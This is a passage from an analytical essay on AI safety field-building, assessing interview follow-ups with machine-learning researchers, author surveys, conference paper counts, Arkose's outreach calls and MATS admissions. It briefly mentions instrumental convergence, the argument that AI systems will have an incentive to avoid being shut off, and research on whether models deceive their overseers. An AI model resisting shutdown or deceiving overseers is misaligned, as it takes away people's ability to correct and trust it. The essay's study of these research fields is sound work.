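The email did not define a "new action" either. It could have meant a research project, an extra paragraph on risks in a paper, or a conversation with a colleague. Gates suggests that some of the people who said no to alignment research may have got a colleague involved, which wouldn't have changed their own work. Some of those who reported no new action added comments about projects or decisions, so they seem to have had something substantial in mind, but others may have counted smaller steps.

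This may have affected the two groups unequally, which would make it matter more. The "no" label includes people who had told Gates that they already worked on near-term safety. A robustness or fairness researcher could easily add something to her work after an hour's discussion of AI risk, and she would then count as someone who acted without being interested. An interested theorist who was waiting for a suitable alignment problem would have had no action to report.

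The short follow-up could have widened the same difference. Five months is enough time to change a lecture, but a PhD student who wants to add an alignment project has to find a question, persuade a supervisor and probably finish a paper first. The email also didn't include a question about whether the interested people's conditions had been met. If nobody had shown them a good problem by July, their not acting matched what they had predicted.

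The replies also went to Gates, who had conducted the interviews and plainly hoped they had done some good. In the same month Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub, a short-lived project for outreach to AI researchers. According to its closing retrospective, its overall goal was to encourage machine-learning researchers to be more interested in alignment. People who had liked talking to Gates may have been inclined to say that the conversation had changed something, so 15% is more likely too high than too low. This can't easily explain the zero, though, because any interviewees who had expressed interest only to be polite would presumably have been polite in July too, and said yes.

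Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the 12 would have done the same thing anyway. Some may have read about new models that spring, or followed a colleague's suggestion, and then credited the interview. In the AI Safety Field Building Hub retrospective, Gates says the outcome that matters is the number of people who took up alignment research and would not otherwise have done so. Gates also admits never having done an impact assessment. The follow-up figures can't replace one, because they don't show how many people took up alignment research or how many would not have acted without the interview.

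### What did go with later change

Interviewees who said during the conversation that they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later. Of the 58 people who answered when asked whether they had changed their mind, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. Among the 50 who also replied to the follow-up email, the correlation between saying they had changed their mind and reporting a lasting effect was 0.49 (p = 0.0004). This is hard to attribute to chance, even with the many other comparisons in the analysis.

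This result is also unsurprising, because the two questions are nearly the same. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so the 24 don't represent the whole group. Still, people's answers held up over five months, and seven of the 19 who had said no and later replied also reported a lasting effect. Some of them presumably kept thinking about the arguments after the call.

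The evidence is weaker for actions. None of those 19 reported a new action, while 12 others did, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for none out of 19 runs up to about 18%, which includes the 15% rate among everyone who replied. Gates reports a correlation of only 0.15 between a changed mind and new actions. Gates recommends asking people whether they have changed their mind as a "litmus test" of how a conversation went. The question is probably a good test of whether they will remember the conversation as important, but there is little sign so far that it identifies who will act.

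Whether interviewees had changed their minds was also almost uncorrelated with their interest in alignment work (a correlation of 0.04). A researcher can, for example, revise her view of when AGI will arrive and still continue with her own research.

The other possible predictors do no better. As one would expect, people who accepted the alignment argument reported a new action more often (nine of 47, or 19%) than those who did not (two of 33, or 6%). The pattern was reversed for the argument about incentives, with five of the 46 people who accepted it (11%) reporting a new action, compared with seven of the other 36 (19%). It would be odd if accepting one argument made people more likely to act and accepting the other made them less likely, so most of this is probably noise.

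Working in computational neuroscience or biology had the strongest correlation with new actions. The published figure implies that four of the seven people in that field reported acting, compared with eight of the other 75. Perhaps those four found something in the conversation that applied to their work. But nobody predicted this correlation, the results by field were erratic throughout, and four people are too few to justify recruiting neuroscientists in particular.

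### A test that could settle the matter

A better study would ask everyone the same questions, including people who think AGI will never come. It would ask separately whether they already work on long-term safety, whether they might, and whether they plan to take a specific step within a year. It would also need to define long-term safety.

The follow-up would then ask whether the person has taken any of those same steps, such as starting a project, submitting a paper, applying for a post or a grant, or changing jobs. The form should keep this separate from whether a conversation caused any of the steps. It should also ask whether the person's conditions were met, because looking for a problem and finding none is a very different result from forgetting about it. Follow-ups after one and two years would give slower changes time to appear.

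Somebody other than the original interviewer should collect the answers and check them against public records such as papers, laboratory pages and job histories. These records are imperfect evidence, since a project can run for a year before anyone outside hears of it, but interviewees can't adjust them to please an interviewer. Whoever classifies the records should not know which interviewees had expressed interest.

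If 25% of interested researchers act within the period and 10% of the others do, a study would need about 60 interested people and 190 others to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. This assumes that about 24% are interested, as among the interviewees who responded to Gates's question. If the true share were 13%, the study would need about 460 participants to include 60 who were interested. At a reply rate of 5%, recruiting even 250 participants would take 5,000 emails.

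Such a study would show whether interest predicts action. To find out whether a conversation causes people to act, researchers would have to choose at random who gets one. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to help animals through their work, randomly invited 68 of 134 applicants to a one-hour careers call and sent the rest an apology. It ran a similar trial of an online course with 321 applicants. In both trials, it registered its plans in advance and surveyed people six months after they applied.

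In the trial of the calls, the share of people who said they had secured a new role that they thought could help them do more for animals was about ten percentage points higher among those invited to a call than in the control group. But more people dropped out of the control groups than the invited groups, so those who remained may not have been comparable. Rethink Priorities, another organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also compared applicants' jobs on LinkedIn before and after, which avoids both the dropout problem and the risk that people give the answers they think are wanted. It warned that 7.5 to 13 months was probably too short for most people to carry out their plans.

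A trial with machine-learning researchers would face the same difficulties. It would need about 100 people in each group to detect that a conversation raised the share who act from 10% to 25%. A rise from 5% to 10% may be more realistic for a change of research direction, and detecting it would require about 435 people in each group.

The study of prediction is much cheaper because it doesn't require interviews. Surveys of conference authors already reach far more people than one interviewer can. If a survey's organisers asked about interest and plans, and kept a secure link between each person's answers and name, they could look up the same people's papers and jobs two years later.

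## Surveys of published authors, set against what the field publishes

Surveys have reached far more machine-learning researchers than Gates could interview. About two-thirds of the conference authors who responded wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Only about 6% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2025 were on safety, by a fairly narrow definition. These figures don't directly compare what researchers say with what they do, because the survey question was about what society should do, and the surveys and the paper count defined safety differently.

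### What the surveys asked

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a September and October 2019 survey of people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents had a mean h-index of 14.4, compared with 19.7 in a sample of non-respondents, and 33% of respondents were PhD students, compared with 20% of that sample. The results therefore overrepresent people early in their careers.

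The safety questions went to 284 of the respondents. They first read that AI safety research makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. They were then asked "How much should AI safety research be prioritized" relative to today, with the tech industry, the academic field and governments as examples of who might prioritize it. Eighty-four answered "much more" and 109 answered "more", together 68% of the group. Another 68 chose "about the same", 15 wanted less, and eight did not know.

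AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 and again in the summer of 2022 how much society should prioritise AI safety research. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that 69% answered "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016. Grace kept the questionnaire as close to the 2016 version as was practical, so comparing the two shows change over time better than comparing surveys by different teams. In 2022, 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors took part, but many questions went to a random subset of them, so the 69% may be based on fewer answers.

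The next edition, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report "broad agreement" that research aimed at minimising risks from AI should be prioritised more. They checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes a skewed mix of groups less likely, but within each group, people who worry about AI could still have been more likely to respond.

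Zhang's survey defined safety research differently from the 2016 survey, so the rise from 49% in 2016 to Zhang's 68%, followed by 69% in 2022, may not mean that opinion shifted before 2019 and then stopped. In 2016, safety research meant work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and the examples included long-term existential risks and policy. Zhang and colleagues replaced this definition after consulting safety researchers, and their examples included neither. They give the 2016 figure as 47% and warn that the different definitions may explain some of the increase.

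Wording can greatly change the answers to these surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two events sound nearly the same. Changing the definition of "AI safety" in a question could easily move an answer by several percentage points.

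The increase from 49% to 69% may have come from people who entered the field already thinking that safety needed more work, rather than from researchers changing their minds. The surveys drew on authors with recent papers, and many of those in 2022 would not have been publishing in 2016.

### A judgement about society's budget

Respondents can tick "much more" without giving anything up, because the question does not mention what would get less money or attention. Zhang's wording also refers only to institutions, so the answer does not imply that respondents plan to do the work themselves.

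Other answers in the 2019 survey suggest that people readily give priority to many things when they don't have to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues listed 13 problems, including privacy, fake content online and the safety of self-driving cars, and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully. Each respondent rated five problems. On a scale from 0 to 3, almost every problem averaged around 2.5.

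One question did mention drawbacks. Respondents had to say whether research institutions should hold serious discussions about ethics before publishing potentially harmful work, taking into account drawbacks such as the demand on researchers' time. Fifty-nine per cent agreed, a little below the 68% for safety research, but the two questions also covered different subjects, so the drawbacks may not explain the difference.

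Researchers can want more safety research without being very afraid of AI. In the 2022 survey, Grace found that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, while 25% put the chance at zero. If the people who answered this question and the one about safety research were comparable, at least a fifth wanted more safety research while putting the chance of such an outcome below 10%. Some of them were probably thinking of problems like unreliable medical software or biased hiring tools.

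The published accounts of these surveys include no question about whether respondents planned to work on safety themselves. The closest question is in Zhang's survey, where respondents rated their familiarity with safety research. Forty-two of the 284 (15%) chose the top score, which meant "very familiar", for example because they had worked on it. Because safety research was defined so broadly, that group may include many people who worked on robustness or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and had no particular interest in long-term safety.

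Zhang's team did ask respondents about their own conduct on another subject, lethal autonomous weapons. Of the 306 people asked, about three-quarters opposed other researchers working on them. The survey then asked these opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to do such research. Seventy-five per cent said they would avoid the project and 61% said they would sign a petition, but even in this hypothetical case only 42% said they would resign or threaten to.

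### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Researchers might take more interest in long-term safety if they knew more about it. Organisations that run courses and introductory calls have reason to hope so, and the surveys contain some evidence on the question.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people more familiar with safety research gave it a higher priority. In a regression, each extra point on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale went with an average increase of 0.100 on the priority scale, which ran from -2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). The standard error, a measure of uncertainty due to chance, was 0.049, so the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 0.20. After the team adjusted for gender, workplace and where people had studied and worked, the estimate was 0.086 with a standard error of 0.047, and the interval includes zero. Neither estimate was statistically significant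 after correction for testing several relationships.

Even at face value, the relationship is weak. Familiarity accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation in answers on priority, calculated from the published counts. The regression predicts a score of 0.71 for someone who has never heard of safety research and 1.11 for someone who knows it very well. A score of 1 means "more", so even people who had never heard of safety research typically leaned towards giving it a higher priority. In the adjusted analysis, men scored 0.48 lower than women and people of other genders, a larger difference than the 0.40 between the two ends of the familiarity scale.

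Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 (10%) responded. All respondents had postgraduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. They rated their familiarity with four terms from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's argument that AI systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

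According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. More than a third of respondents therefore knew at least something about it.

Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, so many people who barely knew the term for this idea must have accepted its main claim. Asking whether researchers know the term partly measures whether they have read a particular literature, because they could have met the same argument in a newspaper or worked it out independently.

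The main evidence for Field's conclusion is a correlation of -0.23 between knowing the term and agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. People more familiar with the term agreed somewhat less, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement.

This has at least two possible explanations. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about it. A microbiologist who fears pandemics probably knows more about past outbreaks than a colleague who doesn't, but her reading may not have caused the fear.

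The make-up of Field's sample favours the second reading. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their average answers, given to two decimal places, are consistent with a group of seven people. They strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27. They also knew the safety terms better, as expected of people who had chosen safety as a career.

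A group this small can produce most of the correlation. Suppose the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.1. Even if familiarity made no difference to the others' beliefs, the correlation across the whole sample would be around -0.2. These averages are assumed, but the example shows why the analysis needs repeating without the safety researchers.

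Field's survey also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough for Field to conclude that the passages had an effect.

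If people are sceptical only because nobody has explained the arguments to them, an explanation should make them less sceptical. But this one took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The Gates interviews explained the arguments much more fully, and 40 of the 97 researchers still never accepted the alignment argument.

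Some of Field's respondents also explained their objections to the warnings. One said that a trend on a graph does not show what comes next, because progress may level off. Another said that current language models have broad knowledge but no goals of their own, and a third was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. These objections can be disputed, but none of them stems from unfamiliarity with jargon.

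Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts than the others did. This correlation is weak and comes from a small, self-selected sample, so it is poor evidence that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. The evidence that sceptics haven't done the reading is poor for the same reasons.

Some people are probably sceptical because they have never met the arguments, but neither survey shows that this explains much of the scepticism. People can also agree that the risks deserve concern without being alarmed by them. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

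### What the field publishes

Publications are a better guide than opinions to what researchers work on. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the most recent count, covers 69,290 papers accepted for the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract. A paper counted as safety only if aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe was at least as important as its other goals. The row for 2021–22 is calculated by subtraction.

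| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 126 | 16,935 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

Silva criticizes the field for ignoring racism and other harms that already affect people, and describes safety as the dominant framing for assessing AI, so Silva has no interest in making safety research look neglected. The classification is less certain than the exact counts suggest. When a second language model classified a sample of the papers, it agreed with the first on 85% of them about whether safety or ethics was central enough to count, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

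Some of the growth also comes from a change in what researchers study. Silva classifies work on attacks that fool image classifiers as reliability research and work on attacks that fool large language models as safety research. A security specialist who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots has therefore entered the safety count, though she may see it as the same job. Silva found that the share of safety papers devoted to attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability's share fell from 56% to about 33%, though the number of papers on it grew.

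The total depends heavily on the definition. The next table shows several possible counts for 2020 to 2025. Some of the shares are calculated from the published counts.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Only control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk (Silva) | 28 of 69,290 | 0.04% |
| Safety alone, without ethics (Roytburg and Miller) | 2,874 of 102,329 | 2.8% |
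| Silva's full definition | 2,182 of 69,290 | 3.1% |
| Safety, including papers that mix it with ethics (Roytburg and Miller) | 3,483 of 102,329 | 3.4% |
| Safety and ethics together (Silva) | 6,408 of 69,290 | 9.2% |

The 28 papers in the first row cover the topics closest to the catastrophes that many long-term researchers fear, such as controlling an untrustworthy system and testing whether a model deceives its overseers. But 0.04% is too low for long-term safety research as a whole, because papers on interpretability or alignment training may have the same purpose. Silva's full definition is probably too broad, since many papers on interpretability or on attacking chatbots are about present-day products. The true figure is presumably between the two, but readers often can't tell from a title and abstract why someone did the work.

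Roytburg and Miller's totals are close to Silva's mostly by coincidence. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explanations of narrow models, which Silva puts in a separate category. They also include workshop papers but not the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. Silva compared the papers that appear in both collections. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning, and the rest as ethics.

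*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a still wider definition. It reviews 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by searching databases for work on making AI safe, robust or aligned. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes whether a system would accept correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk can exclude researchers committed to safety for other reasons.

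Their broader definition of the word is close to the one Zhang's respondents read in 2019. Many of the 68% may have wanted more research on robust and trustworthy systems, much of which Silva's figures exclude. Comparing the 68% with Silva's 6.4% therefore overstates the gap between what researchers want and what they publish.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of how many people work on safety full time. Papers often have several authors, and engineers who test models inside companies may publish nothing. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had written only about safety in the papers they collected, but just 1,233 of them had written more than one paper. The other 8,401 include new PhD students, occasional co-authors and people who tried a single project, as well as some who work only on safety but rarely publish. The 1,233 may not all work on safety full time either, because they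 may have published on other subjects outside the collection.

### Why the two figures are compatible

Suppose two researchers in a group of 100 work on safety, and 69 of the 100 think there should be more such work. Doubling it would take two more people, so at least 67 of the 69 could carry on with their own research without hypocrisy and still get what they asked for.

The same calculation can be done with the real figures if papers are treated as roughly equivalent to people. To double the 2025 share, another 6.4% of papers would have to be on safety. If supporters made up 69% of authors and wrote all of these extra papers, only about one supporter in eleven would have to change subject. In 2022, when the share was below 1%, it would have been about one in ninety. Fewer supporters would need to move if new students or people from outside machine learning wrote some of the papers.

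Supporters of more safety research also have good reasons to leave the work to others. A specialist in medical imaging may think that a colleague who already studies language models would make faster progress on alignment. If both want more safety research and only the colleague changes subject, they have divided the work sensibly. Similarly, most people who support a larger public budget may never do the work it pays for.

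Safety's share of conference papers, by Silva's definition, was more than eight times as high in 2025 as in 2021–22, so in one respect the 2022 respondents have got what they wanted. The survey question was about priority relative to "today", so the answers don't show whether someone who wanted safety to have more priority in 2022 would now be satisfied. The paper counts also don't show whether that person contributed to the growth, since newcomers could have written most of the additional papers.

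Following up named respondents would help to answer this. Zhang and colleagues already had some of the necessary data, since they surveyed people who had taken part in the 2016 survey and collected public information about respondents' workplaces and citations. But they promised not to release individual answers, so another team would have to ask its own respondents for consent at the start.

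## Arkose: calls with 311 machine-learning professionals, 2023-2025

Arkose, the nonprofit that Gates founded after the interview study, held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. Arkose reports that 78% of those who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. This is far more encouraging than Gates's follow-up, in which 15% reported a new action at work, but it is based on guesses people made just after the call.

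### What Arkose offered

Each week, Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people from its database and invited them to book a call. It chose people who had published papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, all leading machine-learning conferences, and who it thought were most likely to benefit. They included PhD students, professors and company engineers.

The calls lasted 10 to 79 minutes and averaged 37. They covered large-scale risks from AI, research directions close to the person's own field, and specific jobs, grants and training. Many of Gates's interviewees had wanted a concrete problem near their current work, and Arkose tried to offer one. Arkose could also introduce people to one of 41 safety experts, and it kept public lists of papers and openings. Only 4% of people had a second or third call, so Arkose mostly relied on a single conversation, usually shorter than Gates's interviews.

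When asked how it approached people who had not sought it out, Arkose said it often stressed "the simple legitimacy of the work", meaning that researchers can publish on safety at top conferences and get funding for it. With professors, it usually discussed grants that were open at the time. These points address what a researcher might lose by taking up safety work.

### From email to reported effect

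Overall, 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded. The rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates as director in mid-2024. Arkose gives two explanations. Brook worked from Britain, so Americans had to book calls in their morning, and Arkose had ranked its contacts in late 2023 and was now reaching people it thought less likely to be interested. The second explanation matters more to anyone repeating the project, because it suggests that response rates will keep falling as outreach widens.

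The published figures also suggest that many responses did not lead to calls. At 200 emails a week for 18 months, a 2.3% response rate would mean about 360 people responded, but only 179 calls came from Arkose's emails. Either Arkose did not keep up that pace, or about half of the people who responded never had a call.

The table shows what is known about the 311 people who did. Some of the head counts come from published percentages.

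| Group | People | Share of all 311 |
|---|---|---|
| Came through Arkose's emails | 179 | 58% |
| Gave feedback after the first call | about 162 | 52% |
| Said the call accelerated their involvement | about 126 | 41% |
| Set goals for a later check-in | 114 | 37% |

The figure is 41% if everyone who gave no feedback would have said no, and 88% if they would all have said yes. The true figure is somewhere between, and probably below 78%, because people who found a call useful have more reason to fill in a feedback form.

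Most of the reported accelerations were short. After 161 calls, Arkose had 86 feedback forms. About 53 people reported an acceleration of up to three months, 12 reported three to 12 months, three reported a significant change of trajectory, and the other 18 reported no acceleration. After 223 calls and 115 forms, the most common answer was one to three months, which 42 people chose, and the number reporting a significant change of trajectory was still three.

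The result did not depend much on who made the call. Among people who gave feedback, 79% of those called by Gates and 76% of the 38 called by Brook reported an acceleration. An organisation that copied the calls might therefore get similar feedback without Gates.

### What "accelerated" asks for

The form asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety work. To answer, a researcher had to predict what she would do next and what she would have done without the call, then estimate the time between the two. Arkose summarized the results in the past tense, although researchers answered before any of this had happened.

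The question makes sense for someone who already has a plan. An engineer who meant to look for safety jobs in September, and hears of a suitable one in June, can reasonably claim three months. A computer-vision researcher who has never considered safety has no planned date to bring forward. Her "involvement" could mean starting her first alignment project, in which case "three months" would understate the call's effect, or reading two papers and losing interest, in which case it would overstate it.

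In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), the economists Smith, Whalley and Wilcox tested how well people judge a programme's effect on their own lives. They used experiments on three American employment programmes to estimate how much each one had helped different participants, then compared these estimates with the participants' own answers about whether the programme had helped. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third, where they think a better-worded question may explain the difference.

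*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, looked more closely at one of the two failures, a job-training programme. Participants' answers followed how much service they had received and how well they were doing afterwards, but not the programme's estimated effect. The professionals who spoke with Arkose may have judged their calls in a similar way. A professor who leaves a call with three grants to apply for and an introduction to an expert may well conclude that the call will make a difference because it provided so much.

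People can also misjudge the size of a real effect. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in a business-plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. Winning improved firms' growth and chances of survival, but the winners overestimated by how much.

In a trial of cash grants and business training in Africa, however, the economist Pamela Jakiela and her co-authors found that participants had "remarkably accurate" beliefs about how the programmes affected their choice of occupation. Occupation is closer than earnings or sales to what Arkose wanted to know. But many of McKenzie's winners and the American trainees misjudged effects that had already happened. Arkose's callers had a harder task because they had to predict an effect.

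The 78% therefore shows that most people who replied thought well of the call and expected to do something sooner because of it. This is closer to an intention than an action, and it is vague because the published answers don't include what they expected to do.

### Six months later

Arkose sent a second form six months after each call to ask what people had done since. In a funding application written after 223 calls, Arkose reported 12 replies. Five respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done new research that they said they would not otherwise have done.

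These are real actions, but Arkose did not say how many people had received the form. Not all 223 had reached the six-month point, though the 12 who responded were probably a small minority of those who had. People who changed jobs after a call may have been more likely to reply than people who did nothing, so five in 12 is likely to be well above the true rate.

Six weeks after introducing people to an expert, Arkose asked them whether they had spoken with the expert. Of the 14 who gave feedback, nine had, and all nine rated the connection as valuable or extremely valuable. The 114 people who set goals came closer than the others to a definite intention, but Arkose's closing post doesn't give the number who met their goals.

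A reader of that post asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research. Arkose answered that caution about data privacy made it hard to share specific successes, and pointed to its six-month form. Privacy is a good reason to withhold names but a weaker reason to withhold totals, because a hypothetical figure such as "six of 311 now work on safety full time" would identify nobody. Arkose offered some of its unpublished analysis to prospective donors, so they may have seen better evidence than the public has.

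Even with complete job records, measuring the calls' effect would have required a randomised trial like the one Animal Advocacy Careers ran. To run one, Arkose, a small organisation with a falling response rate, would have had to turn away about half of the people who wanted a call.

### Newcomers and people already on their way

Arkose spoke to two quite different groups, and by its last fundraising appeal, 62% of its calls had been with people it had emailed itself. Arkose judged after these calls that 46% of the people had known nothing about AI safety beforehand. Another 25% were "sympathetic", meaning they had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the subject. The remaining 29% knew more.

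The rest of the callers applied on their own or came through other organisations, such as the MATS training programme and the careers service 80,000 Hours, and were generally more familiar with AI safety. Arkose began calls with newcomers by discussing why anyone might worry about large-scale risks, but could go straight to which employers were hiring and what they wanted when callers already knew the field.

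Some of the callers quoted on Arkose's website were already moving towards AI safety. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had realised that his research vision resembled that of the alignment community, and wanted a guide to its culture and funding. Hannes Whittingham, a machine-learning scientist, felt better prepared for a career change he had already planned. Arkose presumably chose its happiest callers for the page, so the testimonials show how a good call could help someone already on the way into the field, but not how often an unprompted email brought in someone new.

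Arkose believed that much of its real effect came from the people it emailed, because they might never have come across AI safety otherwise. This is plausible, but the published acceleration figures combine these people with those who came by other routes. After 223 calls, about 147 people had come through Arkose's emails and 76 by other routes, and about 89 had reported an acceleration. If those 89 included all 76 people who came by other routes, only 13 of the people Arkose emailed would have reported one. The real number is surely higher, since not everyone fills in forms, but the public figures don't show how much higher.

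If most of the accelerations came from people who already intended to move, the calls helped them act on that intention, as planning does in the health studies. If newcomers reported accelerations just as often, one conversation could also create an intention where there had been none. Separate percentages for the two groups would have helped considerably to show which was the case.

### Why Arkose closed

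In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building and several minor ones. Several said it came close to their funding bar but didn't meet it. Arkose appealed publicly for at least $200,000, enough to run for another year, and then closed. Funders gave it little feedback, and often none, so their reasons are mostly unknown.

Cost may have been one of them. Arkose expected to spend about $1,000 per call at its existing size. It received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023 and $10,000 more later. If it had spent all of that by the time it closed, the 311 calls would have cost about $2,200 each, although the money also paid for setting up the organisation and running the website. Arkose called bringing a professor's involvement forward by one to three months "a great outcome". Spending $2,200 to gain three months would be very good value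 if the professor used them to run a safety research group, but poor value if she only started reading about safety earlier.

Arkose acknowledged in its funding application that the project might fail. It said the whole approach might be "just too hard", because changing research direction in mid-career is a lot to ask of people who have only just learned about AI safety. It also said the field might not be short of researchers, or might be short only of exceptionally talented ones.

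Marius Hobbhahn's experience supports the first of these doubts. As a PhD student in Germany, he discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly other PhD students, in anything from short chats to invited talks. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that most were more open to the concerns than he had expected, and many asked how they could contribute. But they often preferred to describe their existing topic as safety rather than change it much, and even those who thought the problem was really big "rarely change their actions". Hobbhahn kept no systematic count and did not follow up with people as Arkose tried to, so these are his impressions. He still recommended these conversations, partly because academics who take safety seriously also review papers, allocate funding and teach students.

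Readers of Arkose's closing post were more hopeful. One thought the data suggested Arkose had been doing a good job, and thought no other organisation was filling its place. Arkose remained enthusiastic about this kind of outreach and thought the right team could have an impact, but warned of risks. When a reader asked why funders had not been persuaded, Arkose guessed that they may have worried that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in safety. It had given a similar reason for not growing quickly, saying it did not want experienced professionals to see the field as junior or inexpert.

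The worry is reasonable, because Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful. He suggests this is because their standing depends on their current field, students have little authority with them, and they have seen earlier periods of excitement about AI fade. He also found that people took him less seriously when he began by talking about extinction.

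What will put people off is hard to predict. Hobbhahn says that detailed arguments like those of the researcher Ajeya Cotra usually worked well in conversation. Yet *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a comparison of introductory texts, found that researchers tended not to like Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Such arguments may work better in conversation because the listener can interrupt.

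Arkose thought that few people found its calls actively unhelpful, and it offered to share examples. But the feedback form never reaches people who were irritated by the email, and people irritated by a call may not bother to fill it in.

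## Training fellowships and the number of jobs

Training fellowships report far more career moves than Gates or Arkose did. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which gives people a mentor, funding and an office for a few months of safety research. In 2026, MATS claimed that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. But every MATS fellow had applied, whereas Gates and Arkose mostly wrote to researchers who had not approached them. About 6% of MATS applicants in summer 2026 got an offer.

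### How MATS chooses and trains its fellows

The figures below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis of the fellowship's admissions data.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
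| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and this step removed another 1,187 people. The rest chose particular mentors, whose groups reviewed and ranked them. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 63 went on a waiting list.

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, alone or alongside other tracks. For that track, MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' topics, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. If each part is marked out of 100, an applicant who earns 80 for research gets 40 points towards her total with directly relevant experience, but only 24 with distant experience. She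 would need 46 more marks for technical execution to make up the difference.

MATS has a good reason for this, since a fellow has only 12 weeks to produce something. But it also puts machine-learning researchers who want to leave a distant subfield at a disadvantage, and field-builders often hope to attract such people.

MATS fellows work in Berkeley, London or remotely. According to MATS (2026), most agree on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, then work on it independently with regular help from a research manager. They write a proposal or research plan and present a poster at the end. About 75% continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so for most fellows MATS is more like a temporary research job than a course.

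Most fellows are also early in their careers. Of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 programme, 48% were still studying for a degree and only 10% had a PhD, according to MATS. MATS says machine-learning experience is helpful but not required, and many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics or policy research. MATS's results are therefore weak evidence about what an established machine-learning researcher would do.

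### Where the alumni went

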